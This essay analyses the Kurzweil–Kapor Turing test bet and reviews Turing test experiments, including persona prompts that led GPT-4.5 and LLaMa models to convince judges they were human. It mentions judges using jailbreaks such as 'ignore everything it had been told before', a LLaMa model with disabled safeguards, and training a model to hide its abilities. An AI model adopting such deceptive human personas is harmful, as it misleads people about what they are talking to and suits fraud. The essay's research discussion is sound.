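A weaker form of the argument still works. People can answer questions that nobody has ever answered in writing, because they can consult their memories or imagine the situation. Someone who is asked whether it is harder to pull on a wet sock or a wet glove can think about her own hands and feet. A machine must work out the answer from what people have written about socks, gloves and wet cloth, and in this case it probably can. Kapor's argument depends on there being enough questions of this kind that a machine cannot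 answer. Experimenters can test this by having judges ask such questions and counting how often they identify the machine.

The results so far count against the strong version of Kapor's claim, that a machine's lack of human experience would show in every conversation. Rao (2026), in *AI has passed the Turing test*, reported that two language models had convinced people that they were human. But Kapor was writing about a smart judge determined to expose the machine, and each judge in the bet has two hours with it. Success against ordinary judges in a short conversation doesn't show that his prediction about that harder test was wrong.

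Kurzweil has acknowledged a weakness in the machines that fits Kapor's argument. He told TWiT in 2025 that a machine must have a consistent personality to pass, and that the machines were still "getting there". Kapor had written that bodily experience is the basis of memory and identity. A person's memories and temperament are consistent because she has lived one life. Even if machines can describe sensations such as the smell of rain, Kapor will have been partly right about why they fail if judges expose them through contradictions in their invented life stories.

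Kapor was probably wrong about which gaps would matter most. He thought a computer would give itself away by what it did not and could not know. In the same interview, Kurzweil described a friend who spent four days comparing two books, then gave the job to a language model that did it in 40 seconds and, she felt, did it better. A judge who received that comparison in 40 seconds would know she was talking to a machine. To pass, the computer therefore has to "dumb itself down", in Kurzweil's words. This is probably a smaller problem for Kurzweil, because developers can make a machine slower and more ignorant more easily than they can give it the experience of a childhood.

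Kapor's historical argument was sensible in 2002. AI researchers had a poor record of meeting ambitious forecasts, which was good reason to discount another one. But the failures he described came from programs built on explicit symbols and rules, and Kurzweil was right that they were weak evidence about machines that learn to recognise patterns.

The rest of Kapor's case is about whether a machine can pass at all, but the bet is only about whether one will pass by the end of 2029. If a computer first passes in 2031, Kapor will win even though most of his essay was wrong.

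### The same date since 1999

In his 1990 book *The Age of Intelligent Machines*, Kurzweil expected a computer to pass the test between 2020 and 2070, so convincingly that no reasonable person familiar with the field would question the result. By 1999, when he published *The Age of Spiritual Machines*, he had settled on 2029, and he has kept that date ever since.

Kurzweil likes to recall how isolated his 1999 forecast made him. He said Stanford held a conference to examine it, where the experts expected machines to need about a hundred years. He told Science Friday that about a thousand people attended and nobody else thought it would happen within thirty years. He told TWiT that there were several hundred experts. He was recalling the event more than twenty years later, and his account flatters him. It is reasonable evidence that many specialists thought him far too optimistic, but it can't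 replace a survey.

Kurzweil has also long expected people to announce a pass too early. After the 2014 "Eugene Goostman" event, he predicted a long period of dubious claims, according to *How hard should the Turing test be?*. In *Ray Kurzweil*, a 2022 interview on the Lex Fridman Podcast, he kept his 2029 prediction and said a valid test should last several hours and have a sophisticated judge. At the time, he considered language models weak at chains of reasoning.

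ChatGPT's arrival later that year made Kurzweil more confident, but he didn't change his date. When Science Friday asked in June 2024 whether the forecast still stood, he saw no reason to alter it but added that "it probably will happen sooner than that". His book *The Singularity Is Nearer* came out the same month. In notes on the book, the blogger Christopher Wink reports that AI systems have passed the Turing test "as we once knew it", and that the bet concerns a more rigorous version still to come. The distinction is reasonable, and Kurzweil was disciplined to make it, given that he has money on the outcome.

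In March 2025, the host of TWiT's programme asked Kurzweil about the bet. Kurzweil replied that some people thought current models could already pass. He said he had always expected about five years in which people would claim a pass and others would not believe them, and that this period had begun. He thought everyone would accept by 2029 that machines had passed.

He also complained in that interview that the Turing test "is not very well defined". That is true of Turing's paper, but it is an odd answer to a question about the bet. If his forecast is right, "everyone" will include Kapor, who could then concede.

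Kapor does not appear to have conceded, and his argument gives him no reason to until a smart judge has spent the full two hours trying to expose a computer and failed.

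## Have machines already passed the Turing test?

Machines have passed the Turing test if the test is short and the judges are ordinary people. In an experiment first published in 2025, judges chatted for five minutes with a person and with OpenAI's language model GPT-4.5, and picked the model as the human 73% of the time. No program had come close to that in earlier contests, and the most famous previous claim of a pass relied on a very low standard.

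### The prize nobody won

In 1990 the American businessman Hugh Loebner offered a cash prize for a program that could convince judges they were talking to a person, as Port recalls in *Tehisaru tajub kaasroboti inimlikkust päris inimesest ehedamana*. The first contest took place in 1991, and others followed almost every year. Typically, a judge exchanged typed messages with a program and a person, then decided which was the human.

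Each year the organisers gave a bronze medal to the program that the judges found most humanlike. They reserved a silver medal for a program that fooled half of the judges in typed conversation, and a gold medal for one that could also handle sound and pictures. Nobody ever won either. Jones and Bergen noted in *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test* (2024) that the expert judges never declared in three decades that a program had passed.

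The organisers awarded a bronze medal at every contest, even when no program fooled anyone, which encouraged entrants to add tricks such as typing errors to weak programs. Most entrants were hobbyists or small firms, so the prize is poor evidence of what a well-funded laboratory could have built. In 2019 the organisers replaced the human foils and the panel of judges with a public vote. That was the last contest, and it came just before programs appeared that might have won the silver medal. OpenAI released GPT-3, the first language model to become widely known for fluent writing, in 2020.

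### Eugene Goostman and the 30% mark

In 2014 the University of Reading announced that "Eugene Goostman", a chatbot with the persona of a 13-year-old Ukrainian boy, had passed the Turing test. It had convinced 33% of the judges that it was human, just above the 30% pass mark that the organisers had taken from Turing's forecast.

The judges were fooled 33% of the time, so they were right two times out of three, while guessing would have made them right only half the time. Jones and Bergen call the 30% mark arbitrary and prefer 50%.

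The persona also made the result less impressive, because people forgive a child for not knowing things and a foreigner for odd English. The philosopher Markus Pantsar objects in Elaph's *"معركة خاسرة" للبشرية.. كيف أصبح التمييز بين الإنسان والروبوت شبه مستحيل؟* (2026) that the chatbot was not playing fairly, because its failings were roughly those expected of a Ukrainian teenager. "Unfair" is too strong, since Turing allowed the machine every sort of trick. But when a persona excuses bad answers, fooling the judges shows that they are charitable and is little evidence of how well the program can converse. Kurzweil and Kapor both refused to count the event towards the bet, and the persona was one of Kurzweil's reasons.

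### Language models in two-party tests

Jones and Bergen, two cognitive scientists at the University of California San Diego, began testing language models in 2023 with a public online game that used the two-party form of the test. They tried many prompts, the written instructions a language model receives before a conversation starts. Judges called GPT-4 human in 49.7% of the 855 games it played with the best prompt, and called real people human 66% of the time.

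The most successful of many prompts probably owed something to luck, and people who seek out such a game may not be typical judges. Jones and Bergen therefore changed the winning prompt slightly for their 2024 experiment and tested it on new people. They recruited 500 through Prolific, a service that pays people to take part in research, and published their hypotheses in advance. Each participant played one five-minute game. They prompted the model to act as a young person who wrote briefly, used slang, made some spelling mistakes, didn't take the game very seriously and didn't know too much, especially about languages and mathematics. The software delayed the replies so that the model didn't type at an impossible speed.

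Judges called GPT-4 human in 54% of games, its predecessor GPT-3.5 in 50%, and ELIZA, a simple chatbot from 1966, in 22%. They called real people human in 67%. Jones and Bergen concluded that GPT-4 had passed, because judges were no better than chance at identifying it.

That is a generous reading, because the judges treated GPT-4 and people differently. They correctly labelled 67% of the people and 46% of the GPT-4 players, so with equal numbers of each they would have been right about 56.5% of the time. That isn't much better than guessing, but the gap between GPT-4 and the humans was statistically significant. GPT-4 passed if the standard is being judged human 50% of the time, but it fell 13 points short of being judged human as often as people were.

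Jones and Bergen later reported that judges in the same kind of test took GPT-4o, a newer model, for a human 77% of the time. This is higher than the 67% people scored in 2024, but such comparisons in two-party tests depend on how suspicious the judges are. A three-party test removes most of that problem because the judge knows that exactly one of her two partners is human.

### The three-party test

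*Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* appeared as a preprint in March 2025. PNAS published the full version, with an additional experiment, in May 2026 as *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* (Jones and Bergen, 2026).

The participants were 126 psychology students from the researchers' own university and 158 online workers from Prolific. Each played eight rounds, four as the judge and four as the human the judge had to identify. The judge saw a split screen with a person on one side and a machine on the other, sent the first message to each, and had up to five minutes for both conversations together. Messages were limited to 300 characters. The judge then chose which one she thought was human, rated her confidence and gave her reasons, but didn't learn whether she was right.

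Jones and Bergen analysed 1,023 games, with a median of eight messages over 4.2 minutes. They tested the two strongest models with and without a persona, and used GPT-4o and ELIZA for comparison. The win rate is the share of games in which the judge picked the machine as the human.

| Machine | Students | Online workers | Both groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 69% | 76% | 73% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B with persona | 45% | 65% | 56% |
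| LLaMa-3.1-405B without persona | 26% | 47% | 38% |
| GPT-4.5 without persona | 28% | 42% | 36% |
| ELIZA | 18% | 27% | 23% |
| GPT-4o without persona | 17% | 25% | 21% |

Every machine did worse when the judges were students. Jones and Bergen suggest this was because the students had more in common with the humans they were judging and could ask about campus lunch spots or the latest slang. Even so, the students picked GPT-4.5 over a fellow student more than two thirds of the time.

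### Why 73% is stronger evidence than 50%

A test is easy to pass if the machine only has to be statistically indistinguishable from a person. A machine that won 7 games out of 20 would pass, because 7 out of 20 isn't significantly different from half. Almost any machine can pass if the experiment is small or the judges aren't paying attention.

If the judges had been choosing at random, ELIZA would also have won about half of its games. It won 23%, so the judges were trying and the experiment was sensitive enough to detect a bad imitator.

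This check leaves some doubt about the weaker results. Among students, LLaMa with a persona won 49 of 108 games, or 45%, but with a sample that size its true win rate could plausibly be anywhere from 36% to 55%. Jones and Bergen count this as a pass, and it may be one, but at a win rate of 36%, judges would correctly pick the human 64% of the time, noticeably more often than chance.

GPT-4.5's result leaves much less room for doubt. It won 74 of its 107 games against student judges, and judges who guessed at random would produce a result that high less than once in ten thousand experiments. It won an even larger share of its 147 games against online workers. Each judge met GPT-4.5 with its persona only once, so a few gullible people cannot have produced these numbers by being fooled repeatedly.

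But if the judges had been unable to tell GPT-4.5 from a person, they would have chosen it half of the time. They must have noticed some difference and drawn the wrong conclusion from it. Reversing their verdicts would have given the right answer in 73% of the games, so in that narrow sense GPT-4.5 was distinguishable from the humans.

Jones and Bergen reply that people also differ in how human they seem to judges. If two real people competed, one might win most of the time, and nobody would conclude that she had failed. That seems right, because a machine should not fail for being too convincing.

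The 73% does show that the judges had a poor idea of what people and machines are like. They compared each partner with their own ideas of a human and an AI system. One judge who picked ELIZA as the human explained, "I don't think AI would be so rude". By 2025 people expected a machine to be helpful and polite, so a program that ignored their questions could pass for a bored or sarcastic human. GPT-4.5's persona, an introverted young person who used slang, was also nothing like the assistant they knew.

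This advantage may not last. If enough people learn that machines can play sulky teenagers, judges will stop treating slang as a sign of a human. The writer Brian Christian, who once served as a human foil in a Turing test contest, thought the contest to watch would be the one *after* a machine first passed, when the humans came back to win. The foils in this experiment also had no special coaching, and Jones and Bergen wonder whether the foils would have matched GPT-4.5 if they too had received instructions to act like an introverted 19-year-old.

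### Does the persona prompt count as cheating?

Without the persona, GPT-4.5's win rate fell from 73% to 36%, which was not significantly better than ELIZA's. The shorter prompt still told the model that it was about to take a Turing test and had to convince the judge that it was human. It also included the instructions that the foils had received, recent news, and details such as the participants' pay and the current psychology courses.

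Jones and Bergen deny that this undermines the result. Every program needs instructions from somebody. ELIZA's replies, for example, follow rules that its programmer wrote by hand. A language model with no prompt at all would fail simply because it would admit to being a language model. Developers could also train the persona into the model, which would make the prompt unnecessary.

They are right that the prompt is part of the machine. Turing expected programmers to prepare a machine for the game, and he thought it would need to make deliberate mistakes in arithmetic. But the drop limits what the result shows about GPT-4.5 itself. In UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, Bergen remarks that the models can appear human but may be less able to work out how to do so. Jones and Bergen worked that out for them by trial and error, trying five prompts on seven models and keeping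 the combinations that worked best. They then tested their choices on new judges, so this selection did not inflate the 73%.

The prompt could also have been a simple trick like Goostman's, since a machine can easily produce slang and lower-case letters. Jones and Bergen answer that superficial features can make a machine fail but cannot make it succeed, because the judge is comparing it with a real person who also writes casually. This is too strong, because more than a quarter of the judges' reasons concerned linguistic style, such as a typing error, and a machine could win by making more of the "right" errors than the person. Still, slang alone would not let a program answer whatever the judge typed next. GPT-4.5's persona is more impressive than Goostman's because it had to do that too, and an introverted young American has no excuse for failing to understand English.

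### Which questions exposed the machines?

Most judges asked fairly undemanding questions. In 61% of the games they made small talk about jobs or daily life, and in 50% they asked about opinions, feelings, humour or experiences. In 19% they asked whether the partner was human. Only 12% of games included questions about knowledge or reasoning, the kind Turing had imagined when he wrote about chess and sums.

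Judges did best when they did something strange, such as typing nonsense or trying a jailbreak, a message designed to make a language model abandon its instructions. One example is telling it to ignore everything it had been told before. Few judges used these methods, and those who did may simply have been better judges, so the experiment doesn't prove that the methods work. They might work because a person who receives a line of random letters reacts with confusion or a joke, and models are trained on much less text showing such reactions than on ordinary conversation.

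Questions about human experiences and the weather were among the least effective at exposing the machine. This is the result most relevant to Kapor's prediction that questions about human experience would give a machine away. Jones and Bergen attribute it to the training text, which is full of descriptions of being in love or feeling the wind on one's face.

Their 2024 experiment suggested the opposite. Judges who asked about human experiences were right 75% of the time, close to the 78% for those who asked about logic and mathematics. The results of the two experiments are not strictly comparable, because the 2024 test was two-party, used older models, and included games with ELIZA and with real people in its accuracy figures. The models may have become better at describing human experiences they haven't had. Or the figures from both experiments may mean little, because judges were not assigned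 topics at random. An experiment that did this would be a fairer test of Kapor's argument.

Judges who decided a partner was human because it didn't know something were among the most accurate. One wrote that her partner had not known something any AI should know. A machine's knowledge is now more likely to give it away than the ignorance that would have exposed it in 1950. Bergen concludes that the test increasingly measures humanlikeness instead of intelligence.

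Neither the judges' familiarity with language models nor how often they used chatbots predicted their accuracy. However, the judges described their own knowledge in a survey, and Jones and Bergen did not recruit professional experts.

### Fifteen minutes

Judges had only five minutes for two conversations, so critics could reasonably suspect that the judges had run out of time. Jones and Bergen therefore repeated the test with a 15-minute limit and stopped judges from finishing early. They recruited 205 online workers, who played 396 games with a median of 22 messages per conversation. OpenAI had withdrawn GPT-4.5 by then, so the researchers used GPT-5 with the same persona.

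| Machine | Wins | Games | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 with persona | 89 | 150 | 59% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B with persona | 84 | 151 | 56% |
| ELIZA | 16 | 95 | 17% |

The judges again failed to pick out the humans. GPT-5's lead over the humans was only just statistically significant after Jones and Bergen corrected for testing several hypotheses, and LLaMa's lead could easily be due to chance. So the longer test confirms that language models can match ordinary people, but it is much weaker evidence that they can beat them.

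The extra time may have helped the judges somewhat. LLaMa's win rate was 65% with the online workers who had five minutes and 56% in the 15-minute games, while ELIZA's was 27% and 17%. Either drop could be due to chance, though both rates fell by a similar amount. Within the 15-minute games, judges who exchanged more messages were no more accurate.

GPT-5 also did worse than GPT-4.5 had done with online workers, 59% against 76%. The time limit changed along with the model, so either could be responsible. The judges may also have become more suspicious, or the prompt may have suited the older model better.

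### Results on the other side

Several experiments have found machines much easier to identify. Jones and Bergen cite two earlier three-party tests of older language models in which judges identified the machine more than 90% of the time. One was the test by Temtsin and colleagues, which had no time limit.

In *Can Machines Imitate Humans?*, Zhang, Pavarino and colleagues ran far more trials than Jones and Bergen did. They collected answers from 636 people and 37 AI systems on six tasks and conducted 72,191 "Turing-like" tests with 1,916 human judges and ten AI judges. Three of the tasks used language and three used vision, such as naming the objects in a picture. In most of the tests, the judges read or looked at a recorded answer and said whether a human or a machine had produced it, without being able to ask questions.

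In recorded conversations, judges recognised 66% of the human contributions and 47% of the machine ones, an average of about 57%. Judges were almost exactly as accurate with GPT-4 in the two-party test of 2024. This might suggest that machines had nearly passed, even though many of the systems, such as the chatbot Blenderbot and versions of GPT-3, were already old.

Then Zhang and colleagues built a live version, in which a judge questioned a person and GPT-3.5 and decided which was which. The judges were right every time. They could ask personal questions or use technical terms that most people wouldn't know, and GPT-3.5 sometimes refused a question by saying it was an AI program. The length and timing of its replies also differed from those of people typing on their phones.

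The same model had scored 50% in Jones and Bergen's two-party test. The contrast shows how much a result can depend on the format and the prompt, and that a large number of trials does not guarantee a hard test. Judges who only read a transcript cannot follow up on a suspicious answer, so we probably learn more about the Turing test from one live game than from a hundred recorded ones.

Zhang and colleagues then replaced GPT-3.5 with a LLaMa 3 model whose safeguards they had disabled, and ran 188 more trials with 28 people. The judges now made some mistakes, so the refusals had helped them identify GPT-3.5. But they got better at spotting the machine as the conversation went on, whereas in the 15-minute experiment the number of messages made no difference. Extra messages may have mattered more in Zhang's conversations because they were short, with at most eight exchanges.

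They also tested 33 AI experts on the recorded language tasks. The experts were better than other judges at recognising machines, but no better at recognising humans. The sample is small, but the result is a reason not to assume that the students and online workers did as well as people can.

Zhang and colleagues found almost no relation between how well a system imitated people and how well it did on ordinary measures of AI performance. In describing pictures, for example, some more accurate systems were worse at imitating people. Similarly, GPT-4o and ELIZA had nearly equal win rates in the three-party test, although GPT-4o could write working software and ELIZA could do little but rearrange the user's sentences. A machine's other scores therefore can't be used to predict how well it will do in a Turing test.

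Machines can serve as judges too, with mixed results. In the study by Zhang and colleagues, simple statistical programs trained on examples recognised machine text better than people did. Chatbots did terribly at the same job in a live interview. Researchers at Université Paris Cité had seven of them, including ChatGPT and Claude, question 20 volunteers and the same seven chatbots, according to the business magazine Инк. The chatbot judges could ask up to ten questions and knew that the players might lie. They caught a machine in 3 of 98 games, and never caught one that was playing a detailed character, a 21-year-old runner who liked jazz trumpet. On average, they called other chatbots human more often than they called people human. These results are stronger evidence about chatbots as judges than about whether a careful person would have been fooled.

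None of these findings contradicts the 73%, because they come from weaker models, judges who could only read, or systems without a good persona. Ordinary people couldn't tell these models, with this persona, from humans in a few minutes, but the other findings show that this doesn't hold for all machines and conditions. Jones told Elaph that it is hard to argue that the models did not pass, since judges took them for human more often than they did the actual humans. That is a fair claim about the short three-party test he ran.

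### How late was Turing's forecast?

In a three-party test, the 70% in Turing's forecast for about the year 2000 means the machine would win at least 30% of the time.

Goostman reached 33% in 2014, so a strict reader of Turing's numbers could say that his forecast came true 14 years late. But one event, only three points above the 30% threshold, is weak evidence about what an average judge would do. The threshold is also very low. With the online workers of 2025 as judges, ELIZA, a program from 1966, won 27% of its five-minute games, nearly enough to fulfil the forecast. It benefited from judges who expected machines to be polite, which hardly anybody would have expected in Turing's day.

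LLaMa-3.1-405B is a much stronger candidate. With its persona it won 45% of its games against students and 65% against online workers, both well above 30%. Turing didn't make clear whether his five minutes covered one conversation or both, but LLaMa also won 56% of its games in the 15-minute test, which left more than seven minutes for each conversation. The judges were students and paid volunteers, who are about as close to Turing's "average" interrogator as experimenters usually get.

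Meta released that model in July 2024. Turing forecast when such a program would be possible, so the release date matters more than the date of the experiment that showed what it could do. On this reckoning, his forecast came true in 2024 at the latest, after about 74 years instead of the 50 he had allowed. GPT-4, released in 2023, might have met the forecast with the right prompt, but its good results came from two-party tests.

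Some scholars would not accept even this. *The Turing Test*, an article in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science written before the three-party results, dismisses all claims of a pass because no reported test had followed Turing's conditions. On Copeland's reading, the machine's target is set by a game in which a man pretends to be a woman, and Jones and Bergen did not run that game. Running it would probably not have changed the verdict on GPT-4.5, which would have missed the target only if the man had fooled the judges in more than 73% of his games.

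Turing's 1952 estimate of at least 100 years for a test with no questions barred has fared worse than his 1950 forecast. Jones and Bergen let the judges type whatever they liked, including nonsense and jailbreaks. If a few minutes of free questioning are enough to count, machines did in 2025 what Turing had not expected before 2052. By that standard, his 1950 forecast was about a quarter of a century too optimistic, and the estimate he made less than two years later was at least that much too pessimistic.

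## What separates the tests already passed from the bet's test?

The language models that passed the short tests faced students and paid volunteers for five or fifteen minutes. In the bet, each judge questions the machine for two hours, and the committee can pick judges who are good at telling machines from humans. Someone also has to organize the test and prepare a machine for it.

If none of these differences mattered, Kurzweil would be in a good position. GPT-5 beat its human opponent in 59% of the 15-minute games. A machine that beats each foil 59% of the time has about a 63% chance of beating at least two of three foils, and therefore of ranking in the upper half of a judge's list. As a rough estimate that treats all the comparisons as independent, it would do so with at least two of three judges about 70% of the time. Kurzweil's chances therefore depend heavily on how far a machine's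 win rate would fall with longer interviews and better judges.

### Two hours instead of fifteen minutes

A longer conversation gives the judge more chances to catch a mistake. In the 15-minute games, the median conversation had 22 messages, about 11 of them from the candidate. At that pace, a candidate would write about 88 messages in two hours, and probably more, since a judge in the bet talks to one candidate at a time.

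Suppose that every message has the same small chance of giving the machine away for good. The figures below are an invented illustration.

| Chance that one message exposes the machine | Survives 15 minutes | Survives two hours | Survives with at least two of three judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 99% | 92% | 98% |
| 0.5% | 95% | 64% | 71% |
| 1% | 90% | 41% | 37% |
| 2% | 80% | 17% | 8% |

The 15-minute experiment could not distinguish the first three rows. If judges caught the machine in one game in ten and guessed in the rest, it would win 45% of its games instead of 50%. With about 150 games per model, the margin of error was eight points either way. So a machine that appears to pass at 15 minutes might go undetected in nearly every two-hour test, or it might fail most of them.

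The table probably overstates the danger, because a machine that does well in the first hour is likely to do well in the second. Human foils also contradict themselves, and a judge who knows this will forgive an occasional slip.

The most obvious place for a machine to slip is its invented life story. If it says it grew up by the sea and a judge asks which bus it took to school, it has to make up an answer that fits everything else it has invented, while a person can just remember. The number of possible contradictions grows faster than the number of invented facts, because any two facts might conflict. Twenty facts form 190 pairs, and 100 form 4,950. A judge with two hours can ask about the bus at the start and again near the end.

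A language model may not detect that a new answer conflicts with an earlier one, even when it has both available. It normally receives the whole conversation again each time it writes a reply, so plain forgetting should not be a serious problem. Even 176 messages of 300 characters come to only about 53,000 characters, and current models can take in far more.

Fatigue could help either side. Each foil has to type for six hours in a trial, and tired people write less and get irritable, so a machine that stays cheerful throughout may look odd. But a judge with eight hours of interviews will get tired too, and may stop checking.

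None of the experiments described so far tested a model for anything close to two hours. Jones and Bergen suggest that tests of an hour or several hours might be more exacting, and leave them to future work. In their five-minute experiments, judges were more accurate in longer games against LLaMa. But those judges could stop whenever they liked, so the ones who kept going may have been more careful. When every game lasted 15 minutes, judges who sent more messages were no more accurate.

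Temtsin and colleagues set no time limit, and their judges identified GPT-4-Turbo in 36 of 37 games. Temtsin and colleagues suggest that short limits may explain why other researchers reported passes. Their own data give this idea little support, since game length did not predict whether the judge was right. But the data are also weak evidence against it, because only one judge was wrong about the machine, and almost all the errors in the analysis therefore came from the game in which a man imitates a woman.

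The prompt is a more likely explanation. Temtsin and colleagues told GPT-4-Turbo to use formal language, write up to two sentences, and answer questions "strictly". This is close to how people expect a machine to write, and nothing like the slangy persona that worked for Jones and Bergen. They also told it to wait before answering, which a model can't do by itself because separate software sends its text. Unless the researchers' software added a delay, the speed of the replies may have exposed the model.

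In the same experiment, judges took a median of 12 minutes to decide about the machine. They took a median of 24 minutes in the man–woman game, which they found much harder and got wrong more often than not, and nearly all had finished within 44. Two hours is therefore much longer than most people choose to spend even on a hard case. The second hour may add little unless the judges in the bet arrive with a plan.

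### Judges who are good at it

Money and clear instructions may make ordinary judges more careful. Rahimov, Zamler and Azaria (2025), in *The Turing Test is More Relevant Than Ever*, tested the same small language model in two settings. In the first, judges chatted with one partner for two minutes and received 50 cents whatever they answered. In the second, judges chatted with a human and the model side by side for five minutes. The judge and the human foil each earned another 50 cents if the judge was right, and both had to pass a short quiz on the instructions.

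| Model | Correct in the simple test | Correct in the stricter test |
|---|---|---|
| With a humanlike persona | 18 of 41 (44%) | 22 of 31 (71%) |
| Without a persona | 28 of 41 (68%) | 27 of 29 (93%) |

The stricter test looks much better, but the table makes the comparison look cleaner than it is. In the simple test, every partner was a machine, so somebody who called everyone a machine would have scored 100%. The 44% therefore partly reflects how trusting people were. Rahimov and colleagues also changed the length, the format and the pay together, so nobody can tell which changes helped. They also list fatigue among the study's limitations, though the stricter sessions lasted only about nine minutes on average.

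Practice seems to matter more than a 50-cent payment, at least for written text. Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025), in *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks*, hired freelancers to read non-fiction articles and judge whether a person or a machine had written each one. Four of the first five people tested either did not use language models or did not use them for writing. These four flagged 57% of the machine-written articles, but also about 52% of the human ones, which is close to guessing. The fifth, who edited machine-written text every day, judged almost every article correctly.

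The researchers then recruited four more people with similar backgrounds, who also did well. The majority vote of these five practised readers was wrong about one of 300 articles, though nobody had trained them or told them which answers were right. Neither paraphrasing the machine's articles nor instructing it to make the text sound more human fooled them as a group.

This seems to conflict with Jones and Bergen's finding that people who used chatbots often were no better as judges. But they asked about chatbot use in general, whereas the good readers in the other study used language models for writing and editing. Someone who regularly edits a chatbot's prose will remember which words it overuses, which someone who only asks it for recipes may never notice.

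It is uncertain how far this carries over to live chat. The practised readers relied on words that language models overuse, such as "crucial" and "testament", and on formulaic structure and vaguely optimistic conclusions. A chat reply such as "lol same" contains none of these clues. A slangy persona also exploits the habit of treating informality as a sign of a human author. One of the five readers had this habit and caught 87% of GPT-4o's articles, but only 17% of those by o1-pro, a newer OpenAI model, and none once the researchers had told o1-pro to sound human.

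On the other hand, a judge in the bet can ask for longer samples, because the rules set no limit on the length of a message. She could ask each candidate for 500 words about their worst holiday. The machine could refuse, as a human might, but the refusal would look suspicious if all three foils wrote something. Judges have two hours, so they could spend part of the interview on the task at which Russell and colleagues found people so accurate.

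Kapor's representative on the committee should therefore look for people who edit machine-written text for a living, and should test them before choosing them. Their confidence isn't enough to go on, since the unskilled readers rated theirs at 4 out of 5 on average. Computer science professors may judge no better than a good copy editor. The bet's rules don't require expert judges, though, and Kurzweil's representative could fairly object that Turing wanted average ones.

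The choice of human foils also affects how hard the test is. One trader on Manifold imagined a high-quality test with AI experts as judges and people with science doctorates as foils. Expert judges would make the test harder for the machine, but expert foils might make it easier, because a candidate who can explain protein folding would not stand out among them. If the foils were a bartender, a nurse and a retired bus driver, the machine would have to leave most of its knowledge out of its answers.

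### A machine that is willing to pretend

Developers sell language models as assistants, so they train them to be quick, knowledgeable and polite, and many of the models say they are AI systems when asked. These traits can give a model away in a Turing test. Before their experiment, Temtsin and colleagues screened commercial chatbots, already prompted for the game, by asking them "Are you a bot?" and "Are you a man or a woman?" They rejected any that admitted to being a bot or avoided naming a gender.

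A machine can hide its speed with a simple delay, but faking ignorance is harder. The model has to guess what a particular invented person would know, and stay consistent about what that person doesn't know for two hours. For example, a person who can't name the capital of Australia probably shouldn't explain the country's constitution an hour later. In PsyPost's *Modern AI is often judged to be more human than actual humans*, Jones says that well-prompted models can show the same humour and fallibility as people, and his experiments support this for 15-minute conversations.

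A prompt may not be enough to pass the bet's test, and a serious entrant would probably need special training. Its developers could hold practice interviews, collect the judges' verdicts and train the model to avoid whatever gave it away.

A commenter on Manifold overstated the case in arguing that no one would ever train an AI to lie as much as the test requires, and that this "pretty much guarantees" Kurzweil should lose by the letter of the rules. GPT-4.5 lied successfully with only a prompt. Meta lets anyone download its LLaMa models, so people can retrain them without asking the company, and Zhang and colleagues had already tested a LLaMa model with its safeguards disabled.

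The strongest models, however, are usually available only as online services, which their owners can restrict or withdraw, as OpenAI did with GPT-4.5. An entrant using one needs the company to cooperate, or at least tolerate its entry, until the session ends.

Several groups have some reason to build an entrant. Kurzweil has his reputation at stake, which must be worth more to him than the $10,000. Companies that sell artificial companions want characters who stay consistent over months of conversation, and their work could help even if they never enter the test. Researchers who study deception might build one to measure the danger. Temtsin and colleagues point out that no mature methods exist for testing how well chatbots deceive people, and think the imitation game could serve as a warning.

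The same danger gives large companies a reason to stay away. A machine that can pass for human through two hours of hostile questions would also be very good at romance fraud, and few companies would want to advertise that they had trained one.

Prestige is a weaker motive for trying to pass the Turing test than it used to be. *Beyond the Turing Test* (2026), from CHIA, a Cambridge University centre for AI research, describes "The next Turing tests", an article published in Science that August and co-written by a CHIA member. The article argues that researchers largely abandoned the Turing test as a formal benchmark years ago. It proposes asking whether a machine's strengths suit a particular role, whether working with it empowers people, and whether its use benefits society as a whole, rather than whether it can imitate or replace a person. Those are sensible questions, and if laboratories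 adopt them, fewer people will spend a year preparing a machine to hide its abilities so that it can pass as human.

### Somebody has to hold the test

A session is not very expensive. With three trials, the judges work 72 hours in total and the foils 54. Paying them all $30 an hour, the most that Russell and colleagues paid their readers, would cost $3,780. At $200 an hour, the cost would be $25,200, more than the whole stake. Preparing the machine could cost far more than either amount.

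Organising the test may be the bigger obstacle, since somebody has to bring the committee, judges and foils together. Long Now doesn't appear to have announced a committee or a date. *A Wager on the Turing Test* mentions "the final one in 2029" as if that session were certain, but doesn't name anyone who must arrange it. One trader on Manifold didn't think any tests were planned, while another thought Long Bets sounded committed to organising at least one in 2029.

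In 2017, Gwern questioned how much effort Long Now could put into its betting site. He counted 29 bets in the 15 years since the launch, most from the first few years. Excluding Buffett's, the open bets totaled about $42,000 by one of his counts and $60,000 by another, so the Turing test bet made up between a third and a half of the money. He estimated that Long Now's share of the fund's growth on such a sum was less than $1,000 a year, which he thought probably wouldn't pay for a part-time employee to work on the site for two weeks a year.

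He blamed the compulsory even odds, the low return on the stakes and a lack of publicity, and recommended that Long Now either reform the site or wind it down. He also asked Long Bets about the fund and sent it a list of expired and badly worded predictions to remove. It replied briefly that it intended to review the fund's performance publicly at the end of 2017 and would keep the list in mind if it ever updated the site.

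Gwern suggested that if Long Now closed the site, it could end any bet with an unclear result by paying the money to the charities the bettors had named, which he said their agreement allows. Kurzweil and Kapor's bet could then end without a winner.

This seems unlikely so close to the deadline. The bet was the site's first, and a public test in 2029 would probably bring the site more attention than anything since Buffett's victory. But Kurzweil shouldn't leave the arrangements to Long Now, because he could lose by default if nobody holds a session. If he called a session before 2029, he could also choose the machine, whereas the rules don't make clear who chooses it for the final session. An ordinary commercial chatbot picked for its fame would very likely fail.

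### Is the rest just engineering?

When the 73% result for GPT-4.5 came out, one trader on Manifold acknowledged that the test lasted only five minutes but called the result strong evidence that AI could already pass the full test, or would very soon. Another agreed that the result was useful but said the test was far from a high-quality one. Researchers disagree similarly. Jones and Bergen conclude from the 15-minute games that the models' conversational ability holds up in substantially longer interactions. Temtsin and colleagues call claims of a pass premature and think their test may not be worth repeating until several more generations of models have come out.

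Rahimov and colleagues argue that brief exchanges fail to expose weaknesses in long-term coherence and abstract reasoning. This is reasonable, but their experiment is weak support for it because they used a model with one billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a neural network), while the LLaMa model in the three-party tests had 405 billion. Even so, their model fooled 29% of the judges in their stricter test, and one 400 times larger would probably do better.

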